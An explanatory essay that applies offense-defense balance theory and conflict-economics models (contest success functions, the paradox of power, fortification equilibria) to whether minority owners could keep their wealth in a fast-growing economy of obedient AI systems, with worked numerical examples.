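# The offense-defense balance and whether absolute wealth protects minority owners

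## What is being asked, and how attack and defense are compared

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war and international security, compares how hard it is to attack with how hard it is to defend. It is usually measured in money, as the amount an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defense. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1970s, and their broadest prediction is that war is more likely when attack has the advantage than when defense does. By the time Lynn-Jones surveyed the field in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (2001), scholars had used the idea to explain alliances, arms races, the outbreak of the First World War and the conflicts in the former Yugoslavia. Writers on computer security and artificial intelligence have since borrowed the term to ask whether a new technology helps attackers or defenders more.

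The same comparison bears on whether minority owners can keep their wealth. A minority owner is a person, firm or state that holds a small part of the economy. Suppose that AI makes the economy grow very fast and that every AI system faithfully obeys its owner. A minority owner may become very rich and still have something to fear, because the other owners also have obedient AI systems, and more of them.

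### A richer owner with a smaller share

In a hypothetical economy worth $100 billion, an owner begins with $1 billion, or 1% of all wealth. All wealth earns 10% a year. The owner consumes 3 percentage points of that and reinvests the other 7, while everyone else reinvests everything. One of the others is a rival who begins with $10 billion.

| | At the start | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's wealth | $1 billion | $5.4 billion |
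| All wealth | $100 billion | $1,078 billion |
| Owner's share | 1% | 0.5% |
| Rival's wealth | $10 billion | $108 billion |
| Rival's wealth, as a multiple of the owner's | 10 | 20 |

The owner is 5.4 times richer than before, and nobody has taken anything from them. Their share has still halved, only because they live off part of the income and the others do not.

On one view this owner has become safer, because protection depends on the absolute amount the owner can spend. Suppose the owner sets aside 1% of wealth for defense, and closing every way in costs $40 million, however hard anyone attacks. The defense budget starts at $10 million, which is too little, but reaches $54 million after 25 years, which is enough. The rival's $108 billion then makes no difference, because the rival has no way left to attack. The rival also has less reason to try, since the holding is now worth a twentieth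 of the rival's fortune instead of a tenth.

Others would say that only the owner's share of wealth matters, because the attacker's fortune grows too. Suppose that no amount of spending closes every way in, and that an attacker gets through by spending $15 for each dollar the owner has put into defense. The rival, like the owner, sets aside 1% of its wealth, but for attack. At the start, the rival has $100 million for this and would need $150 million, so the attack fails. After 25 years, it has $1,083 million and needs about $814 million, so the attack succeeds even though the owner now spends more than five times as much on defense as at the start. On these numbers, the rival can first break through in the fifteenth year.

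The $40 million and the $15 are invented figures, and each calculation is correct given its assumption. The first treats defense as a task of fixed size, while the second assumes the task grows with the attacker's resources. Whether absolute wealth protects an owner therefore depends on what the owner is defending, against whom, and how much each extra dollar adds to attack and to defense.

### What the definitions compare

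The $15 is a cost ratio, written k, which is the number of dollars an attacker must spend to overcome one dollar of defense. When k is above 1, defense is cheaper than attack. Many scholars mean something close to this by the offense-defense balance, but they disagree about what to include in the ratio, and that affects what a minority owner can conclude from it.

Lynn-Jones restated the definition of the offense-defense balance he had defended in 1995, which is the amount a state must invest in offense to offset an adversary's investment in defense. He traced this approach to Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article on the security dilemma (the problem that one state's arming for its own safety makes its neighbors less safe) inspired much of the later work. One can also ask, from the defender's side, whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defense to offset a dollar of attack. Both versions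 compare budgets. Whether a state benefits from striking first with the forces it already has is a separate question, although the two are often linked.

On this narrow definition, technology alone sets the balance, and because technologies spread, the balance is the same worldwide at any given time. A new weapon can shift it by making an old task cheaper, as cannon did for armies attacking castles. A civilian advance can also shift it by lowering the price of an existing weapon. If tanks favor the attacker, for example, cheaper tanks favor the attacker more.

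Glaser and Kaufmann's 1998 article *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* also uses a ratio, the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. But this ratio applies to a particular pair of states in a particular military scenario. By Lynn-Jones's account, it includes geography, nationalism, and whether an attacker can use captured resources to help pay for the conquest. It excludes each side's total power, and also skill, by assuming that both sides choose the best forces and strategies they can. Each pair of states has two balances, because A's cost of conquering B is a poor guide to B's cost of conquering A.

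The political scientist Stephen Van Evera defined the balance broadly, equating it with the feasibility of conquest and counting alliances, military doctrine and the popularity of governments as part of it. His critics replied that so broad a concept includes relative power, which makes "war is likelier when conquest is easy" nearly true by definition. This objection matters especially here, because if the balance already includes who is richer, we cannot ask whether a favorable balance protects the poorer side. Wealth and the cost ratio therefore have to be kept separate. In the example, the rival has 20 times the owner's money and the cost ratio k is 15, and whether the owner is protected depends on which number is larger.

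Lynn-Jones concluded that scholars should choose a definition to suit the problem instead of looking for a single correct one. For a minority owner, the pairwise version looks like the right choice, because such an owner faces several balances at once. A rival who wants to seize a data center and run it has to capture it intact and then hold it, while one who only wants it out of action can wreck it, which will usually be cheaper. A thief targeting the owner's accounts may need only a single software flaw. Each of these attacks has its own k, and a high k for one does little to protect the owner if another is low. An owner with assets spread over many places also faces different odds from one with everything on a single site, even when both use the same locks and guards.

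A single ratio is still too crude for most conflicts, because it implies that an attack always fails below some level of spending and always succeeds above it. Economists who study conflict instead use a contest success function, a formula that takes the attacker's and the defender's investments and returns the attack's expected success, such as its chance of working or the share of the property that changes hands. An extra dollar then shifts the odds a little, and the shape of the formula determines whether the odds depend on how much each side spends or only on the ratio between the two amounts.

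### Whether anyone can measure it

Lynn-Jones acknowledged that the technological balance probably cannot be measured directly. He compared it to inflation, which is easy to understand but hard to measure, so governments track the price of a somewhat arbitrary basket of goods. He described a possible equivalent for warfare, in which the US Army would stage a battle each year at its training center at Fort Irwin, California. The defending commander would get a fixed sum to buy any conventional weapons at current prices and would have to hold a position. The attacking commander would get more and more money until the attack succeeded at a set rate, such as 70% or 90% of the time. The sum the attacker needed would be that year's balance.

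The exercise shows what a real measurement of k would require. Running it at many budgets would trace out a contest success function, and k would be one point on that curve. The exercise also has limits, some of which Lynn-Jones pointed out. Nobody can run it for past centuries, and it would not reveal what leaders at the time believed about their chances. It also holds everything except technology constant, whereas other things also vary in real wars.

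Stephen Biddle's criticism concerns that last limit. In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* (2001), he challenged a concept he acknowledged was widely used. As Lynn-Jones summarized his view, the outcome of a modern battle depends mostly on how armies use their forces. Attackers break through when they mass at one point, disperse and hide their troops, keep the defenders from firing freely, and move fast through any gap. Defenders help them by deploying too thinly in depth or by keeping no mobile reserve. Biddle held that these differences matter more than technology or the size of the armies. According to a 2005 review, his book *Military Power* makes a milder claim, that the use of forces matters as much as size and technology do. In a summary by the Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, the use of forces includes tactics, doctrine, experience, morale and leadership.

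If even the milder version of Biddle's claim is right, k depends on how well an owner uses its forces and not just on its weapons. Two owners with the same budget and equipment could then have very different prospects. As Lynn-Jones noted, one may not learn how well a state uses its forces until it has fought a war. An owner has to decide how much to spend before then. It is unclear whether skill would matter more or less in an economy full of obedient AI. If every owner can buy equally competent planning, differences in skill might shrink and technology would count for more. But if the best planning goes to whoever can pay most for it, skill becomes another advantage of having a larger share.

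A second group of critics tested the theory against history. Lynn-Jones reported that James Fearon, Biddle and Keir Lieber had each checked whether some version of the balance explains who wins battles or how often wars occur, and found that it does not. At a conference on the theory in September 2000, Dan Reiter argued that it was time to abandon it. Van Evera maintained that his own version passes many such tests. The evidence from nuclear weapons is mixed, even though most supporters of the theory regard them as the clearest case of a defensive advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but they ran a vigorous arms race that a defensive advantage should have made pointless.

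These failures matter less here because how often wars break out depends on ambition, fear and misjudgment as well as on cost. A theory of war's frequency can therefore fail even if the cost ratio still matters a good deal to who would win. The tests of battle outcomes are harder to dismiss, and they are a reason to treat any single value of k as rough. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) defends a limited role for the balance on similar grounds, arguing that technology and geography together affect whether aggression can achieve anything, and so whether rivalry turns into war.

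### Whether it ever changes much

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, treated attack and defense as comparable but denied that new technology shifts the balance between them much. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, he wrote, and hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over. US military spending on cybersecurity rose by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which he judged to be in line with the growth of the economy and of its online part. Reading a human genome became about a million times cheaper with no noticeable change in biological attacks. His main evidence was a graph of war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The death rate swings widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, although weapons changed over that period from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. He concluded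 that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to upset the balance.

If he is right, a minority owner could plan around today's cost ratios, which would remove one large source of uncertainty. The owner could still be unsafe, since in the example the owner loses even though k stays at 15 throughout.

The graph does not support the conclusion, though. Ben Stewart, in a reply to the essay, objected that many things besides the balance affect the death rate in war, and that Tabarrok had left out the standard cases. He pointed out that castles favored the defender until cannon could defeat them, and that machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders a clear advantage in the First World War. That war also shows why deaths are a poor measure of the balance. Strong defenses can produce a long stalemate that kills many people, whereas an easy conquest may kill rather few and still leave the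 losing side with nothing. The death rate can therefore stay steady while the ability of one side to take from another changes greatly. The survival of small holders would be a better historical measure. One prediction that Lynn-Jones listed is that states become fewer and larger when technology makes attack easy, because only the large ones can hold out.

The evidence on computers is also weaker than it looks because, as a second commenter pointed out, governments disclose so little about their offensive cyber operations that outsiders can hardly judge the balance. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed to weapons that nobody has built, such as bombs designed to poison whole regions with fallout. These would not appear in a graph of past deaths, however feasible they were.

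Tabarrok also offered an explanation for the stability, though he called it underdeveloped. Attackers have to defend too, since an invader has to hold what it conquers and a hacker needs good security. Because everyone has to do both, a technology that favors one may leave the distribution of power roughly unchanged. This may give the minority owner some protection, because the rival in the example has $108 billion of its own to guard against other owners, and money spent on guarding is not available for attack. But overwhelming the owner would take only about 1% of the rival's wealth, so the rival can probably afford both. The explanation also fails for an attacker who wants only to destroy. Wei Dai, another commenter, observed that someone who sets out to ruin everything with an engineered disease has nothing to defend.

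Timing is another difficulty. One respondent accepted that attack and defense return to equilibrium in the long run, and asked how long that takes and what happens in the meantime. A decade in which attack is unusually cheap barely shows on a graph that covers six centuries. But an owner with half a percent of the world's wealth might lose all of it in that decade, and a later recovery of the defense would not bring the property back.

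## When the amount of defense counts and when only the ratio does

The owner with $1 billion stayed safe under one assumption about defense and lost to the rival under another. Both assumptions were very simple contest success functions, and economists use more flexible ones. We can test what each function implies for a minority owner by multiplying both sides' spending by the same number and seeing whether the attacker's chances change. If they don't, growth that enriches everyone at the same rate leaves the owner as exposed as before.

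### Three formulas for the same fight

The most widely used formula depends only on the ratio between the two budgets. With a weight for defense added, it gives the attacker's chance of success as

A^m / (A^m + θD^m)

where A is what the attacker spends and D is what the defender spends. The weight θ (theta) measures how much defense counts relative to attack. The exponent m, which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, called the mass effect parameter, measures how strongly the odds respond when one side pulls ahead. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, the economists Grossman and Kim used a weight of this kind to tell offense from defense.

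Doubling both budgets multiplies every term by 2^m, which cancels, so the attack's chance of success stays the same. If the rival has $100 million for attack and the owner has $10 million for defense, with m = 1 and θ = 15, the attack succeeds with probability 100 / (100 + 150), or 40%. If both budgets are ten times larger, $1 billion for attack and $100 million for defense, the probability is still 40%.

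In the worked example, though, the rival's budget went from 10 times the owner's to 20 times. How much this hurts the owner depends on m. The table keeps the cost ratio k at 15, meaning that an attacker who outspends the owner 15 to 1 has an even chance. (In the formula, k equals θ^(1/m).)

| Exponent m | Rival's chance at the start | Rival's chance after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 43% | 55% |
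| 1 | 40% | 57% |
| 3.42 | 20% | 73% |
| Infinitely large | 0% | 100% |

Under the all-or-nothing rule in the bottom row, the larger force (after weighting) always wins. Hirshleifer noted that Lanchester's equations, a model of combat from the First World War, amount to this limiting case. The values 0.70 and 3.42 are estimates from real battles, discussed below.

Hirshleifer's own proposal was that the odds may depend on the difference between the budgets. The attacker's chance is then

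1 / (1 + exp[c(D − A)])

where c measures how much each extra dollar of lead matters. Adding $50 million to both budgets now changes nothing. Doubling both budgets, however, doubles the gap between them, and the weaker side's chances fall.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that the difference form can arise when chance adds a random amount to each side's strength, and the ratio form when chance multiplies it by a random factor. A lucky break worth 1,000 soldiers can save an army of 2,000 from an army of 3,000, but it does almost nothing for 200,000 soldiers facing 300,000. A lucky break that raises an army's strength by 50% helps equally in both cases.

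In the threshold form, the attack fails once D reaches a fixed sum, whatever A is. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, give the example of a state that walls its border. An attacker can go to any gap, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice a wall along half of it. They compare this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border, apparently in large part because of cost. They think it plausible that France would have done better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources.

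The next table compares the three forms. The attacker always spends twice as much as the owner, and a dollar of attack counts the same as a dollar of defense. The exponent m is 1, c is 0.04 per million dollars (a value Hirshleifer used for illustration), and the threshold is $40 million.

| Owner's defense | Attacker's spending | Owner holds out: ratio form | Difference form | Threshold form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
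| $10 million | $20 million | 33% | 40% | 0% |
| $20 million | $40 million | 33% | 31% | 0% |
| $40 million | $80 million | 33% | 17% | 100% |
| $80 million | $160 million | 33% | 4% | 100% |

The difference form can favor a minority owner if defense is effective enough. If each dollar of defense offset $15 of attack, the owner's $10 million would count as $150 million against the rival's $100 million, and proportional growth would widen the owner's lead. This effect of growth assumes that c, which sets how much a lead of a given size matters, stays the same as the economy grows. If a $1 million lead mattered half as much each time budgets doubled, proportional growth would leave the odds unchanged, as in the ratio form.

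### Which form fits

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to hold in near-ideal battles, with uniform ground, full information and weapons that stay effective. He expected the difference form to hold where there are refuges, where information is poor, and where the winner gets tired or distracted. One of his reasons was that a side that spends nothing loses everything under the ratio form if its opponent spends anything at all, but keeps something under the difference form, because even an unopposed victor has trouble finding and extracting all the spoils.

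Even an owner with well-hidden assets can expect to keep less as attackers get richer. With c at 0.04, an owner who spends nothing on defense can expect to keep 12% against a $50 million attack, and less than 2% against a $100 million attack.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these formulas in 2006. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang 2009) supplied some. If two fighters beat one with a certain probability, then under the difference form 1,001 fighters beat 1,000 with the same probability, while under the ratio form it takes 2,000. Hwang built a general formula with a parameter that equals 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form, and fitted it to 315 battles from seventeenth-century Europe. The estimate was 1.13 with a standard error of 0.22, which is close to the ratio form and far from the difference form.

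This is evidence against the idea that absolute wealth protects anyone, but weaker evidence than it first appears. The ratio form predicted the winner in 68% of the battles and the difference form in 65%, so their accuracy was similar. The data leave out cases in which the weaker side hid or gave up instead of fighting, where Hirshleifer expected the difference form to do better. Hwang also did not test a threshold. The ratio form's exponent varied widely, at 0.70 for the seventeenth century and 3.42 for 188 engagements in the Second World War. The Second World War data recorded only ratios of combat power, so they could not be used to test the difference form.

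The chance of a draw also matters, because an owner who fights to a draw keeps the property. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version of the formula that allows for draws by adding 1 to the denominator. If attacker and defender each have a strength of 1, the attacker wins a third of the time. If each has a strength of 10, draws become rare and the attacker wins 48% of the time. In this version, proportional growth hurts the defender even when the two sides are equally strong.

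A constant k is therefore an assumption. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that Lynn-Jones's 1995 definition makes this assumption. It implies that if $3 million of offense is just enough to overcome $1 million of defense, $6 million is just enough to overcome $2 million, which is not guaranteed. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio does not need the assumption because it can take a different value at each level of defense.

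### Two break-even conditions

If k is nevertheless constant, two simple conditions describe when an owner is safe. Both come from arithmetic done for this comparison, not from the works named above.

The first concerns an attacker who wants a profit. An owner with wealth W spends a fraction s of it on defense, so overcoming that defense costs the attacker k·s·W. The attacker could capture a fraction g of the owner's wealth, worth g·W. The attack loses money if k·s·W is greater than g·W, and W cancels:

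**k·s > g**

If an owner spends 1% of the holding on defense (s) and an attack costs 15 times that amount (k), the owner deters anyone who could capture less than 15% of the holding. This is true whether the holding is $1 billion and the attack costs $150 million, or the holding is $5.4 billion and the attack costs $814 million. The result doesn't depend on the attacker's wealth either. An owner with a tiny share of the economy is as safe from a profit-seeker as one with a large share, provided both spend the same fraction on defense and are equally hard to rob.

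The condition does not require attacks to be all-or-nothing. Under the ratio form with m = 1, the first dollar of attack raises the chance of success by 1/(θD), so on average it brings in g/(θ·s) dollars. Each later dollar brings in less, so if the first brings in less than a dollar, no attack pays. This is the same condition as before, because k equals θ when m = 1. With m below 1, as in Hwang's estimate for the seventeenth century, the first few dollars of attack are so productive that some small attack always pays. The owner can keep attacks small but cannot deter them all.

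If k falls, s must rise in inverse proportion. Against an attacker who could capture half of the holding, the owner must spend more than 3.3% of wealth when k is 15, more than 10% when k is 5, and more than 50% when k is 1. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) describes a similar effect between states. When peace holds, easier attack forces each state to spend a larger share of its resources on arms to deter the other.

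Bitcoin is a working example with k near 1. Computers called miners maintain its shared record of payments, and anyone who controls a majority of the computing power can rewrite that record. An attacker therefore has to roughly match what the honest miners spend. *Trust at Scale* (Budish 2024) shows that the running cost of security must then exceed what an attack could gain. Miners have earned about $36 million a day in recent years. Chicago Booth's *Battle around a blockchain* explains that if the potential gain from an attack grows a thousandfold, the cost of security must too. Budish allows for an exception if an attack also destroyed the value of the attacker's specialized equipment, which would make it roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as expensive.

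Real attackers may not make this calculation very carefully. *Military Spending and War*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study, reports that higher military spending has only a modest effect on the amount of conflict, though the effect may be larger between pairs of states. Making war more expensive seems to prevent less of it than a pure profit calculation would suggest.

The second condition concerns an attacker whose only limit is its budget, such as a rival who wants the owner out of the way and does not mind losing money. The attacker has a share y of all wealth and spends a fraction a of it on the attack. The owner has a share x and spends a fraction s on defense. The attack fails if k·s·x is greater than a·y, or

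**k > a·y / (s·x)**

The size of the economy cancels out, leaving only each side's share of wealth and the fraction of that share it spends. If the owner has 1% of all wealth, the attacker has 20%, and both spend the same fraction, k must exceed 20. If the owner spends twice the attacker's fraction, k must exceed only 10. But if the owner spends 1% of its wealth and the attacker is willing to spend 10% of its own, k must exceed 200.

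An owner with a small enough share can't defend it, because defense would take more than the owner has. If k is 15 and the attacker spends 1% of a 20% share, holding out takes just over 0.013% of all wealth. An owner with 1% of all wealth would have to spend about 1.3% of it, and an owner with 0.1% would have to spend about 13%. An owner with less than about 0.013% can't hold out even by spending everything. In the $100 billion economy, that threshold is about $13 million. If the economy grows a thousandfold and shares stay the same, the threshold rises to about $13 billion.

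A profit-seeker attacks only if both conditions fail, because the attack must be both profitable and affordable. With k at 15 and s at 1%, an attacker with 20 times the owner's wealth can afford to break in by spending the same fraction of its own wealth. But if it could take only 10% of the holding, it would lose money, because the attack would cost at least 15% of the holding's value. The owner's share therefore matters most against attackers who aren't seeking profit.

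### What brings absolute wealth back in

Absolute wealth cancels out of the two conditions because every cost in them grows with somebody's budget. It matters when the defensive task has a fixed size, as with the $40 million earlier. Suppose an owner's software has 1,000 flaws and each costs $10,000 to find and fix. Fixing all of them costs $10 million, no matter who attacks or how rich they are. That is 10% of a $100 million fortune, 1% of a $1 billion fortune, and less than 0.2% of a $5.4 billion fortune.

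The owner has to close all the flaws, though. If 990 are closed, an attacker who finds 100 of the original 1,000 at random will, on average, have one that still works. New flaws also have to stay rare. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, which also leads to complete protection at high enough spending, no new flaws appear during the contest.

But a larger holding usually has more to attack. If the owner's systems grow in proportion to the wealth they manage, the $5.4 billion fortune has about 5,400 flaws, and closing them costs $54 million. That is 1% of the owner's wealth, the same share as at the start, so getting richer has not made the owner any safer. The rival's fortune still makes no difference, however, and an owner who could afford to close the flaws at $1 billion can also afford to at $5.4 billion.

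The owner is worse off if the attack surface grows faster than the holding. If each new system connects to all the old ones and the connections can be flawed, the number of flaws may grow with the square of the holding. The richer owner then has about 29,000 flaws and needs to spend $295 million on defense, or 5.4% of wealth. If richer attackers can also open ways in that poorer ones cannot, for instance by bribing staff, the defense needed depends on the attacker's budget, and spending a fixed sum no longer makes the owner safe.

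Fixed costs of attacking also make absolute wealth matter, but they protect smaller owners more than larger ones. Suppose any attack has a fixed cost of $50 million, for planning and the risk of punishment. The attacker could capture 20% of the holding, k is 15, and the owner spends 1% on defense. If the holding is worth $1 billion, an attack breaks even, costing and gaining $200 million. At $5.4 billion, it costs $864 million and gains $1,085 million. Growth alone has made the owner worth attacking, while an attack on anyone with less than $1 billion would lose money. If a rival is limited only by its budget, the $50 million fixed cost hinders it much more when it has $100 million to spend than when it has $1,083 million.

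An attacker may also gain little from more wealth. Suppose a rival values each doubling of its fortune equally and would lose half its fortune if an attack failed. Leaving aside the cost of the attack, a rival with $10 billion would accept up to a 12% risk of failure to take the owner's whole $1 billion. After 25 years, the rival has $108 billion and the owner has $5.4 billion, and the rival would accept a risk of only 6.6%. The owner is better protected because the owner's fortune is now smaller relative to the rival's. If both fortunes had grown in proportion, the rival would still accept 12%.

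Absolute wealth itself protects the owner only if the value of more money to the rival levels off faster than that and the attack still carries some personal risk that money doesn't reduce, such as prison. A rival who already has everything they want may then leave even a large fortune alone. But this must hold for every rival who could afford the attack, and absolute wealth offers no protection against a rival who wants control or rank instead of more to consume.

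## How owners divide resources between producing, guarding and taking

So far the owner and the rival have each set aside a fixed 1% of their wealth for the fight. Real owners would choose these amounts, and each would take the other's likely choice into account. Money spent on guards or weapons can't be invested, so these choices affect total wealth as well as who ends up with it. Economists have modeled this by letting each side decide how much to produce, guard and take.

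### Guarding enough that nobody attacks

In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) distinguished weapons, which are used to take property, from fortifications, which protect it. They were especially interested in a possible equilibrium (a set of choices in which nobody wants to change only their own) where nobody buys weapons and all property is secure.

The ratio formula shows when this can happen. With m = 1, an owner who spends D on fortifications against A of weapons keeps this fraction of the property:

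kD / (kD + A)

The cost ratio k measures how well fortifications work against weapons. An attacker stays away when the break-even condition k·s > g holds, where s is the share of the holding's value that the owner spends on defense and g is the share the attacker could capture. To deter an attacker who could capture everything (g = 1), the owner has to spend more than 1/k of the holding's value on defense, or 6.7% when k is 15.

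We can't tell from the condition whether the owner would want to spend this much. In the table, we assume that the owner builds fortifications first, and that the attacker sees them and then spends whatever amount brings the most profit. All figures are percentages of the holding's value.

| k | Owner spends on defense | Attacker spends | Owner keeps | Owner keeps, minus defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
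| 0.5 | 12.5% | 19% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 0% | 100% | 93% |

When k is 2, the owner spends half the value of the holding and is completely safe. When k is 1, complete safety would cost as much as the holding is worth, so the owner does better to spend 25% and accept losing half. More security does not always leave an owner better off, which is one reason Grossman and Kim call the relation between security and welfare complex.

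The peaceful rows assume that the attacker sees the fortifications before deciding whether to attack. If both sides chose at the same moment, peace could not last, because an owner who expected no attack would stop paying for guards. With k at 15, each side would spend 5.9% of the holding's value and the owner would lose another 6.3% on average. That would bring the owner's total cost to about 12%, compared with 6.7% when the attacker can see the defenses and knows they will stay in place. Defenses that are secret, or that an owner can quietly switch off, therefore deter less than equally expensive ones that are visible and permanent.

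Like the break-even condition, these calculations cover only attackers who want a profit and can afford any attack that brings one.

### Why the poorer side fights harder

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer contenders in a conflict often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. He used the same argument to explain why politics sometimes redistributes income from rich to poor.

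His model has no fortifications. Each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, which they split according to the ratio formula. Heley (2022), in a reconstruction also called *The Paradox of Power*, sets out the equations. In the simplest case, where one side has 60 units of resources, the other has 40 and m is 1, each puts 25 units into fighting. They produce 50 units in total and get 25 each, so the richer side ends up no better off than the poorer one. The poorer side puts 63% of its resources into fighting and the richer side 42%.

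The poorer side fights harder because most of the pool comes from the other side's work and it has little production of its own to give up. For the richer side, extra fighting mostly protects income it would have received anyway, and reduces its production.

When one side has 99 units and the other has 1, the poorer side cannot match what the richer side puts into fighting. It puts its only unit into fighting and produces nothing. How well this works depends on the exponent m. The table includes Hwang's two estimates of m from real battles, 0.70 and 3.42.

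| Exponent m | Richer side spends on fighting (of 99) | Poorer side's share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10.2 | 16% |
| 1 | 9.0 | 10% |
| 3.42 | 3.7 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.9% |

When m is 1, the poorer side starts with 1% of all resources and ends with 10% of all income. When m is about 3.7, its share of income is only 1%, the same as its original share of resources, and at higher values the richer side gains ground. Hirshleifer also noted that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only when conflict is decisive enough. The estimate of m from the Second World War is just below 3.7, so the paradox nearly disappears at that value.

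General economic growth does not change how the two sides divide their resources. If technical progress doubles the output from each unit of productive effort, both sides receive twice as much and still devote the same fractions of their resources to fighting.

Although the paradox favors the poorer side, it does little to help a minority owner facing the $108 billion rival keep a business, because the owner gets the 10% by giving up production and living off the pool. The rival in the model also cares only about its own income. If it were willing to put half its resources into fighting, the poorer side's share would fall to 2% of a pool about half as large.

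The same owner is far richer than most other people, so in conflicts with them the paradox works against the owner. An owner with 99 units who faces a raider with 1 unit spends 9 on fighting, loses another 9 to the raider and ends up with 81. The raider had almost nothing to lose by giving up honest work. Low productivity can also encourage fighting. *Production Conflict Models* reports as a typical result that someone who produces inefficiently may devote a larger fraction of their resources to it. An owner whose AI systems are unusually good at producing may therefore attract people whose own systems are better suited to theft.

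Much of the damage comes from the common pool, because the owner can't secure anything in it. In the earlier table, an owner with fortifications and a k of 15 kept everything by spending 6.7% of its value, while the raider in this example leaves the owner 18% worse off. Whether property can be fortified at all therefore matters a good deal to an owner who worries mainly about poorer attackers.

Two later works limit the scope of the paradox. Hirshleifer's result relies on the ratio formula. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, analyzed the difference form and found that the equilibrium can be peace, submission, insurgency or war, so the poorer side does not always fight. Papazyan (2025), in *Power Consolidation in Groups*, considered power that accumulates over time. When one of three players is far ahead, the others have little incentive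 to build up power, and rising costs keep them from catching up, so the leader pulls further away. When all three are closely matched, they grow at similar rates. This model is closer to the situation of an owner whose share shrinks year after year, and it suggests that the paradox protects owners who are slightly behind better than those who are far behind.

### When growth pays for defense and attracts attackers

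An owner's growth affects how it divides its resources, because attackers will fight over the holding's future value. *The Paradox of Civilization* (Dal Bó, Hernández-Lagos and Mazzuca, 2021) models this problem. A settler, such as a farming village, earns an income from land and divides it among consumption, defense, and investments such as irrigation. A challenger, such as a tribe of herders, sees these choices and decides how hard to attack. The winner owns the land and its income in the next period.

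The settler must pay for defense out of its current income, but the challenger is fighting for later income. Each dollar of investment adds ρ (rho) dollars to later income, and k has the same meaning as before. The table follows from the paper's solution when k is 15. Whenever the settler invests, it invests everything it does not spend on defense.

| Return on investment ρ | Income spent on defense | Next period's income, as a multiple of today's | Chance of keeping the land |
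|---|---|---|---|
| Too low to invest | 7% | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 18% | 2.6 | 100% |
| 10 | 44% | 6.6 | 100% |
| 20 | 53% | 10.5 | 87% |
| 60 | 51% | 30.5 | 50% |

Full security takes a fraction (1 + ρ) / (k + ρ) of today's income. A settler who expects to grow 6.6-fold must spend 44% of that income on defense, even though defense is just as effective as in the row without growth. When ρ exceeds k, the settler stops paying for full protection and accepts some risk instead.

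The table probably overstates the owner's risk by assuming that the challenger never runs out of money, but it also understates the risk by giving the winner only one more period of income, when a real data center or mine would pay out for many. It still shows a danger specific to fast growth. The owner in the running example grew 5.4-fold in 25 years and could raise the defense budget along the way. If the same growth came in a single year, rivals would see the gains coming before the owner had the money to guard them.

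Starting income does not appear in the table because it makes no difference. A settler with ten times the income faces an attack ten times as large. If k is only 1, the settler invests nothing unless ρ is above 4, however rich it starts. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that no level of initial income can produce lasting prosperity when defense is too ineffective. They also argue that a windfall such as foreign aid makes conflict worse in a state that cannot defend itself. In some cases the settler can deter attack only by staying poor. They quote Thucydides, who wrote that the early Greeks planted little and built no large cities because an invader might take everything.

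The result changes when the settler can improve k itself, for example by building a wall. A poor settler still does not build one, because the wall gives no protection until the next period and meanwhile makes the settlement a more valuable target. A rich settler can pay for both the wall and extra guards during construction, after which investment becomes safe. If ρ is 1.5 and k starts at 1, an income more than 36 times the price of raising k by one point is enough to make building worthwhile.

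So absolute wealth does protect the settler, because in the model raising k by one point costs the same whether the settlement is large or small. The example of the software flaws also relied on a fixed price. Wealth would be less of an advantage if the cost rose with the settlement's size, as it does for a wall that must get longer as a city grows.

The first two civilizations illustrate the two routes. Deserts protected Egypt, whose cities mostly had no walls, while Sumer lay open to raiders and walled its cities. Such defenses could take a great deal of labor. One estimate is that the moat of a later Babylonian city took 10,000 men three and a half months. The contrast between Egypt and Sumer fits the model well, but both societies succeeded, so we can't learn from them how many rich settlements began a wall and lost everything before they finished it.

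### Why an even balance costs the most

The settler never attacks anyone, but Trager, Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe modeled two identical states that each choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The loser of a war gets nothing from then on, and the winner no longer needs an army. They found that the states do best when defense has a large advantage, worst in the middle, and somewhat better again when attack has a large advantage.

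The left side of the U arises because deterrence takes more and more resources as attack gets easier, until neither state has enough to sustain it. War follows, but it takes fewer resources as attack gets easier still. One reason is that extra arms matter less. Between equal armies, 1% more arms raises a side's chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points when k is 1, but by only 0.08 points when either attack or defense has a tenfold advantage. When attack is dominant, who strikes first matters more than who has the larger army, so states arm less. Napoleon invaded Austria with 210,000 men and Prussia with 160,000, but he assembled 685,000 for Russia, where distance and poor supplies favored the defender.

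Wars also get shorter as the advantage shifts from defense to offense. In the model, each military operation either settles the war or ends in stalemate and leads to another operation. A war takes 11 operations on average with a tenfold defensive advantage, 2 when neither offense nor defense has an advantage, and 1.1 with a tenfold offensive advantage. The formula behind these numbers was chosen for simplicity, so only the direction of the trend means much.

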